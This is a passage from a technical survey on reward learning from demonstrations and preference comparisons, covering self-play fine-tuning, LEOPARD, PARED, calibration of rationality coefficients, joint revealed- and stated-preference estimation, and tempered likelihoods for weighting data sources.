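Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) pairs each demonstration with an answer generated by an earlier version of the model. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, describes the procedure. In each round, the current model becomes the frozen reference and generates an answer to every prompt in the demonstration data. Training then applies the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred text and the generated answer as the rejected one. The updated model becomes the reference and sampler for the next round.

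Because the same model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, supplies the alternatives and defines the implied reward $\kappa \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss already contains the sampling correction at $\kappa = 1$. A round trained to convergence would then make the model match the writers. At $\kappa = 0.1$ the model would overshoot. Starting from an even split between the two emails, it would send the polite one 99.995% of the time, although only 73% of writers do. Real runs presumably stop long before that point. Each new round also resets the implied rewards to zero, so pairs that had saturated regain their full effect.

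In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the demonstrations. After the first round, with 50,000 constructed pairs, it performed about as well as a model trained by DPO on 62,000 new comparisons. After the second round, it outperformed the DPO model on most of the tests.

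Li and colleagues combined such pairs with real comparisons in Self-Play AIHF. Both terms of their objective use the DPO loss with the same κ, which removes the mismatch in assumed noise between the SFT and DPO losses. As printed, however, the objective draws the alternatives from the current model but keeps the reference fixed at the initial one. Without comparisons, training in small steps would then move the log-odds only $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the way from the initial model's to the writers'. In the email example, the model would send the polite email 71% of the time at $\kappa = 0.1$ and 62% at $\kappa = 1$.

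The table compares three of their methods in the billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter experiments described earlier. The 7-billion-parameter starting model averaged 59.5% on the six tests.

| Method | Demonstration chosen from | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, which uses no comparisons | Two texts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.4% |
| Self-Play AIHF | Two texts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.5% |
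| Direct AIHF | All texts | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |

On the smaller model, keeping the full choice set did better by about one standard deviation of the self-play runs. On the larger model, the averages were almost the same. Self-Play AIHF was 4.4 points ahead on school mathematics but behind on four of the other five tests. These results don't establish which choice set is better.

These results cast doubt on how far constructed pairs can replace judges. SPIN improved the larger model by 0.9 points and DPO improved it by 3.7, whereas Chen and colleagues found that SPIN matched or beat DPO. The starting models differed, and each team ran the competing method itself.

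### A choice against everything the agent has done

Brown and colleagues put many alternatives into one choice set. Their method, LEOPARD, models each demonstration as a choice over all the behaviour that the agent has produced so far:

$$P(\tau_E) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_E))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_E)) + \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{agent}}} \exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a whole sequence of behaviour instead of a text. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, each choice set also includes the lower-ranked ones. The agent's behaviour is treated as preferred to demonstrations of what to avoid. The set grows over eight rounds as the agent learns, and there is no correction for how the agent came to produce its behaviour, so choosing from this set is a new choice, not an estimate of the original one.

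Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss falls below 0.69, the reward ranks every demonstration above all of the agent's behaviour. This guarantee is useful while the agent performs poorly, but once the agent is as good as the demonstrator, no accurate reward can bring the loss that low. For example, with 1,000 equally good alternatives, a single demonstration has a loss of 6.9 under such a reward.

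In practice they had the opposite problem. A poorly fitted demonstration had a much larger loss than a poorly fitted comparison, but the reward model soon learned to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour because the two looked so different. It took longer to learn to separate the two sides of a comparison, since both came from the agent. A few passes over the demonstrations would have been enough, while more passes over the comparisons would have helped.

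LEOPARD was tested on four simulated control tasks with artificial feedback. Runs that mixed kinds of feedback used half as much of each kind as runs with only one. The figures are true rewards averaged over 16 runs, excluding a few outliers for Cliff Walking.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
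| Demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Training on the mixture beat training on comparisons alone on all four tasks, though barely on Lunar Lander, and beat demonstrations alone on two. It also did far better than training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. On Half Cheetah it scored 5,650, compared with at most 1,540 for the sequential approach. LEOPARD had access to rankings of the demonstrations that the older methods couldn't use, which may explain part of that gap. None of the tasks involved language.

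### Alternatives that are too easy

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method, PARED, fits a classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's own answers. The classifier uses eight features, including length, topic and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with the features' squares and products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. As the model improves, PARED refits the classifier on recent answers.

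GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Given a demonstration and an answer from a 20-billion-parameter model, the classifier ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from that model, a judge model preferred its pick to a random one in only 58% of the cases with a clear winner. Wiliński and colleagues point out that telling demonstrations from a model's answers is a different task from ranking that model's answers against each other. They also found that the 16 answers varied little.

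The paper's main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model. It included DPO on pairs built from demonstrations as the preferred texts and saved model answers as the rejected ones. The table gives win rates against the original model, excluding ties.

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | From the original model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO on constructed pairs | 46.9% | 82.0% |
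| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Starting from the original model, DPO on the constructed pairs produced no measurable improvement, although SFT on the same demonstrations worked well. Easy alternatives would cause this, because GPT-5.1 writes so differently from a small model that the loss can become small without the model learning much about what makes the demonstrations good. DPO can also lower its loss by making the model's own answers less probable, without making the demonstrations more probable. The DPO settings may also have been poor, and Wiliński and colleagues report only this one comparison.

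After SFT, the same kind of pairs gave 82.0%, compared with 79.0% for SFT, though the uncertainties overlap. It therefore seems sensible to train on the full likelihood first and add sampled alternatives once the model writes about as well as the demonstrators. The pairs become informative at that point, but their labels also become less reliable, so the sampling correction matters most then.

### Differences that no sample shows

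Suppose every demonstration and every sampled email greets the professor by name. No constructed pair differs in its greeting, so the pairs give no evidence about whether a greeting raises or lowers the reward. The full likelihood does provide this evidence, because its choice set includes emails without a greeting, which the writers never produced.

Texts that are improbable under the fitted reward have little effect on the full likelihood, so most of them can be left out. Sampling loses important information when the fitted reward is wrong for a text that the sampler never produces. For example, if the reward is too high for emails without a greeting, their exponentiated rewards increase the exact partition function, and maximising the full likelihood lowers those rewards. If a fixed pool of samples contains no such emails, the error remains and shows up only when a model trained on that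 reward starts leaving out greetings.

LEOPARD and PARED address this by adding the newly trained model's outputs to the alternatives and refitting. SPIN also draws new samples each round. In the Atari experiments, the extra labels came only from the first clips, so the annotator's later comparisons had to correct the reward model's errors about the agent's new behaviour.

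## Setting the weight: fitted noise levels, gradient balance and held-out tests

Sampling alternatives shrinks a demonstration's choice set. A developer who wants to keep the full set can instead adjust each source's rationality coefficient β and its data weight. The developer can determine the ratio of the two βs from the data, but needs a reason from outside the model to use a data weight other than 1.

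### What two sources can identify

Data from one source determines only the product of β and the reward. If writers send the polite email 73% of the time, β times the reward gap is 0.99, and observing more of their emails doesn't separate the two factors. If judges prefer the polite email 90% of the time, the product is 2.2. If both groups share the same reward, the judges' β is 2.2 times the writers', whatever units the reward is measured in.

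With one reward gap, though, the fitted ratio absorbs any difference between the sources, so the writers' choices alone determine the gap in the writers' units. With $k$ reward weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, the demonstrations estimate the products $\beta_{\text{dem}}\theta_i$ and the comparisons estimate $\beta_{\text{comp}}\theta_i$. The joint model fits these $2k$ numbers with $k$ weights and one ratio, which leaves $k-1$ numbers on which the sources can agree or disagree. When the ratio is fitted, the sources therefore share evidence about trade-offs, such as an apology against a new date, but not about the overall strength of the reward.

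In the sum of the SFT and DPO losses, this ratio is κ. DPO alone can't estimate κ, because a flexible model can offset any change in it by rescaling its log-ratios. Once demonstrations determine the log-ratios, κ can be estimated. The choices of the judges above would imply a κ of 2.2 if the reference model assigned the two emails equal probability.

A developer should estimate κ on comparisons that the model didn't train on, because if the model ranks every training pair correctly, raising κ always improves the training fit. A low estimate wouldn't prove that the judges were careless, since κ can also come out low when the log-ratios don't capture what the judges care about.

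### Merging surveys with market choices

Transport economists faced this problem when they combined records of the trips people took (revealed preferences) with answers to hypothetical questions (stated preferences). Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed estimating both together in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). The two kinds of data closely parallel demonstrations and comparisons. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, list an ambiguous choice set among the weaknesses of revealed-preference data, whereas survey designers control the alternatives.

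Their model gives the survey answers a scale factor μ, which is the ratio of the two βs. They add the log-likelihoods of 255 market choices and 434 survey choices and estimate μ along with the shared coefficients. The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so people seemed about as consistent in the survey as in the market.

Two sources can have similar noise levels and still reflect different preferences. The market choices implied that business travellers valued an hour of travel at about 1,500 yen, the survey answers implied 400, and the joint fit gave 560. Each value is a ratio of two coefficients, so μ cancels and can't explain the difference.

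The standard check compares the joint fit with two separate ones:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(L_{\text{market}} + L_{\text{survey}} - L_{\text{joint}}\big)$$

Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter on market research, explains how to compare such a statistic with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. It attributes the version for comparing groups of respondents to Swait and Louviere. For the rail data, the separate fits have 13 parameters in total and log-likelihoods of −149.25 and −271.18, while the joint fit has 10 parameters and a log-likelihood of −427.59. This gives a Λ of 14.3 with three degrees of freedom. A value at least that large would occur about once in 400 times if the shared coefficients were equal. Morikawa and colleagues don't report this test, and it overstates the evidence somewhat because many respondents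 answered several questions. Still, a developer who had fitted only μ would have missed the conflict.

Noise can also vary within a source. In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly studied 234 rail passengers who each compared about 13 pairs of train services. By the twelfth comparison, the scale factor β had fallen to 0.37 of its value at the second, apparently from fatigue. Since information depends on β squared, an evenly matched pair carries about 13% as much information at the twelfth comparison as at the second. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets the noise level differ between people.

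In another of their studies, 302 bus commuters ranked nine service options. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. The scale factor fell from 1 for the first choice to 0.24 for the eighth. Giving each rank its own scale factor improved the fit greatly, and giving each rank its own coefficients improved it significantly further. Near the bottom of the list, people seemed to weigh the features differently and choose more erratically. Bradley and Daly note that a scale factor requires at least two shared coefficients, which matches the count of $k-1$ above.

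### Calibration with known rewards

If the developer already knows the reward, β is the only unknown. Ghosal and colleagues therefore told people, or simulated people, what each coloured tile was worth, asked for feedback and chose the β that made the responses most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \Big( \beta\, r(c_i) - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(\beta\, r(c)) \Big)$$

The simulations used four known rewards and five responses to each. The fitted β led to nearly the same decisions as the true one. Fitting β also helped when people made systematic errors. With simulated people who were both short-sighted and fixated on extreme rewards, the normalised regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the errors. Fitting β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about chance events, because their best-fitting β changed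 from one reward to the next.

For text, a developer could ask writers and judges to follow a scoring guide. Calibrating the judges would take more responses than calibrating the writers. A comparison gives at most $0.44/\beta^2$ of information about β, so estimating a judge's β to within 10% takes at least 228 comparisons, even with the best pairs. In the ±1 example with 100 positions and θ = 0.5, five demonstrations would be enough to estimate a writer's β that precisely.

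Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They made the demonstration controls awkward on purpose. The game ran at six steps a second, and players kept sliding when they pressed nothing. For each reward, they fitted β to the data from the other four rewards, then inferred the reward as if it were unknown.

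| Feedback used | p-value, fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Whichever the algorithm requested | 0.0001 |

Fitting β significantly improved inference from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the algorithm chose what to ask for, because a wrong β then also makes it ask the wrong questions. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values are probably too small if the tests treated the trials as independent.

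Ghosal and colleagues also advise erring towards a low β. If β is too high, the algorithm treats mistakes as deliberate choices. Suppose a judge compares two emails and picks the one whose reward is one unit lower. That choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward at β = 1 but 0.7% at β = 5, so at a high β a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Their simulations, which measured regret, support this advice.

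However, one step of their theoretical argument fails. They claim that if people never err, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate at any assumed β, but their proof leaves out the partition function. Suppose a judge always picks the better of two emails, and the true reward gap between them is 0.1. At an assumed β of 1, the true gap gives the judge's choice a probability of 52%, while a false gap of 1 gives it 73%, so the true reward does not maximize the likelihood.

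A low β therefore inflates rewards, and Ghosal and colleagues report larger errors in the reward values when β is too low. This inflation is harmless if a robot only needs to pick the best route. It matters more in a joint fit, because inflated rewards inferred from the writers conflict with the judges' verdicts, as in the earlier example with a β of 1/200, so the advice to guess low is safest when fitting one source alone.

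### Coefficients set by hand or by rule

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combine demonstrations and preference comparisons using Bayes' rule. They start with a uniform prior over reward weights, update it with the demonstrations, and then update it again after each comparison. The order doesn't affect the result for fixed data, but they use demonstrations first so that the algorithm can choose better questions.

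They set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and implicitly to 1 for comparisons. This seems to assume that demonstrators are 50 times less sensitive to reward than judges, but the printed formula for the first belief has no partition function:

$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \Phi(\xi)\Big)\, P(\omega)$$

Here ω is the list of reward weights and Φ(ξ) is the features of demonstration ξ. The exponent is linear in ω, so it keeps increasing as the weights move in one direction, until they reach the largest size the prior allows. Doubling $\beta_D$ has the same effect as including every demonstration twice, so in this formula $\beta_D$ is a data weight and does not measure noise.

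On a driving task, one simulated demonstration followed by ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone. Three demonstrations helped more than one in a lunar landing game but did worse than one on a robot-arm task. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the worse result to poorer demonstrations. Three demonstrations also have three times the weight of one, and the formula has no partition function to limit their effect.

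Different parts of one demonstration may need different coefficients. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives every feature its own β. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget about the distance to a laptop. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, identifies the one it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. The old and new sets share one reward but have separate lists of coefficients.

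The data alone can't identify these lists. With $k$ features, two sets of demonstrations estimate $2k$ products, but the model has $k$ reward weights and $2k$ coefficients, so a feature that people ignored looks the same as one they consider worthless. Merker and colleagues therefore assign the coefficients by rule, using two values tuned on simulated data. Features that the robot asked about get the low value in the old set and the high value in the new set, and the other features get the reverse.

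In a study with 12 people, rewards improved only when the robot named the feature. The average change was 0.021 on a normalised scale, compared with −0.018 when the robot simply asked for more demonstrations. The rule assumes that people attended to the named feature, which is plausible only if someone asked them to.

### Why the right β leaves an imbalance

A fitted β corrects the assumed noise, but demonstrations can still dominate the fit. In the ±1 example with 100 positions and θ = 0.5, writers and judges both have a β of 1, and a demonstration has 120 times the information of a random comparison. If the writers' β were 0.2, they would get only 55% of positions right, but each demonstration would still have as much information as six comparisons. A demonstration and a comparison would have equal information if the writers' β were 0.08, where they get 52% of positions right.

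If the model is correct, demonstrations should have this much influence, just as long texts should when token losses are summed. A developer who wants to give demonstrations less weight has to argue that the model is wrong or that the fit should serve another purpose.

The model may be wrong about what people's choices mean. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, consider judges who fall for familiar fallacies. A language model estimates the probability $D_f$ that the chosen answer reflects such a bias, and the comparison then gets the coefficient

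$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D_f)\big)$$

The threshold $t$ and the steepness $k$ come from a validation set with known correct answers. In the default data, three labels in four favour the biased answer. Suppose the biased labels get a β of 0.1 and the correct ones get 1. The best-fitting reward gap then favours the correct answer by 1.6, whereas a β of 1 for every label would favour the biased answer by 1.1. Keeping every β at 1 but giving the biased labels a data weight of 0.1 would favour the correct answer by 1.2. The method needs a detector that can recognise the bias, and no existing detector covers everything that might be wrong with a demonstration.

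The likelihood may also count the same evidence repeatedly, as when a writer's formal mood affects many tokens. Or the developer may care only about predicting judges' choices and use demonstrations as a rough guide where comparisons are scarce.

### Tempered likelihoods

Generalised Bayesian inference gives these adjustments a formal basis. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The generalised version raises each source's likelihood to a power $\eta_s$ first:

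$$P_\eta(r \mid D) \propto P(r)\, \prod_s P(D_s \mid r)^{\eta_s}$$

Raising a source's likelihood to the power $\eta_s$ gives what statisticians call a tempered likelihood. A power of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 discards the source. In the log-likelihood, $\eta_s$ multiplies the source's whole term, so it weights the data and leaves β unchanged. The theory treats the log-likelihood as a loss that connects the data to the reward, so it doesn't require the model of the writer to be true.

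When evidence is repeated, two measurements determine the power $\eta$. Let $H$ be the average curvature of a demonstration's log-likelihood at the best fit, and $J$ the variance of its gradient. They are equal if the model is correct. If the gradients of related tokens point in the same direction, $J$ exceeds $H$ and the fit's stated uncertainty is too small. For one parameter, setting $\eta = H/J$ corrects this. For the 200 correlated tokens in the earlier example, this gives the same weight as before, about 1/21.

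This correction can't detect bias. Suppose the writers in the ±1 example behave as though θ were 0.6 while the judges behave as though it were 0.5, and the developer wants the judges' value. If the demonstrations' estimate has variance $v$ and bias $b$, the power that minimises the expected squared error of the joint estimate is

$$\eta = \frac{v}{v + b^2}$$

With 1,000 demonstrations, $v$ is about 0.000014 and $b^2$ is 0.01, so $\eta$ is about 1/700. Ten times as many demonstrations would divide $v$ by ten, and $\eta$ by nearly as much. All the demonstrations together can never count for more than $1/b^2$, or 100 units of information, about as much as 150 random comparisons provide, because adding demonstrations makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. A developer rarely knows $b$ and has to estimate it from the disagreement between the sources.

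### Rules that pick different weights

Some developers would rather set the weight by a rule than model the errors. They might scale the losses until demonstrations and comparisons produce gradients of equal size or provide equal estimated information. They might instead try several weights and keep the one whose reward model best predicts held-out comparisons.

The table applies these rules to 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 random comparisons of 100-position texts. The third column still assumes that the sources disagree, with writers at 0.6 and judges at 0.5. The last column gives the standard error when both are at 0.5, which makes the model correct. All figures are calculated from the formulas. The held-out rule is idealised because it assumes enough held-out data to find the best weight.

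| Rule | Weight of a demonstration | Fitted θ, sources disagree | Standard error, sources agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 1 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| Equal gradient size | 1/11 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Equal information | 1/120 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| Best held-out log-loss | about 1/700, or 1 if they agree | 0.51 | 0.004 |

Equalising gradients is meant to keep training steady by preventing either loss from dominating a typical step. It barely changes the estimate, because demonstrations with a weight of 1/11 still influence it 11 times as much as comparisons do.

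These figures use the typical gradient of a single observation. If a developer instead rescales the average gradients of large batches to equal size throughout training, the starting point determines the final θ, apart from noise. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.6, demonstrations push it up and comparisons push it down. The rescaled gradients cancel, so training can stop at any value in that range. Training that starts at θ = 0 stops near 0.5, while a model that has already converged on the demonstrations stays near 0.6.

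Equalising information gives each source half the influence on the final estimate, regardless of the amount or quality of its data. This is a reasonable hedge if the developer has no idea which source to trust. If the model is right, however, the resulting standard error is more than five times that of the joint likelihood, equivalent to discarding about 97% of the data.

Only the held-out rule depends on whether the sources agree. It chooses the weight that best predicts judges' choices on pairs like the ones held out. Using θ = 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the loss by only 0.003 nats per comparison, so detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 3,000 held-out comparisons. Distinguishing 0.55 from 0.5 takes about 11,000.

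Accuracy cannot distinguish between the four weights here. Every positive θ predicts the same winner in every pair, so all four are right about 92% of the time. Accuracy changes only if a new weight reverses the order of some texts, for example by making a new date matter more than an apology. Log-loss also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are right, so it is the better measure when the strength of the reward matters.

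Fitting the β ratio is another way to resolve the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 in this example. The fit would attribute the gap to writers with a β of 1.2, and the comparisons alone would then determine θ in the judges' units, with a standard error of 0.04. This is correct if the writers really were more careful than the judges, and their demonstrations would still inform any trade-offs in a richer reward.

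Testing on held-out demonstrations as well as held-out comparisons doesn't determine the weight. Relative to a reward with θ = 0.6, one with θ = 0.5 loses 0.37 nats on each held-out demonstration. That is over a hundred times what the reward at 0.6 loses on each comparison. Adding the two held-out losses would therefore restore the original imbalance, so the developer still has to decide whose choices the reward should predict.
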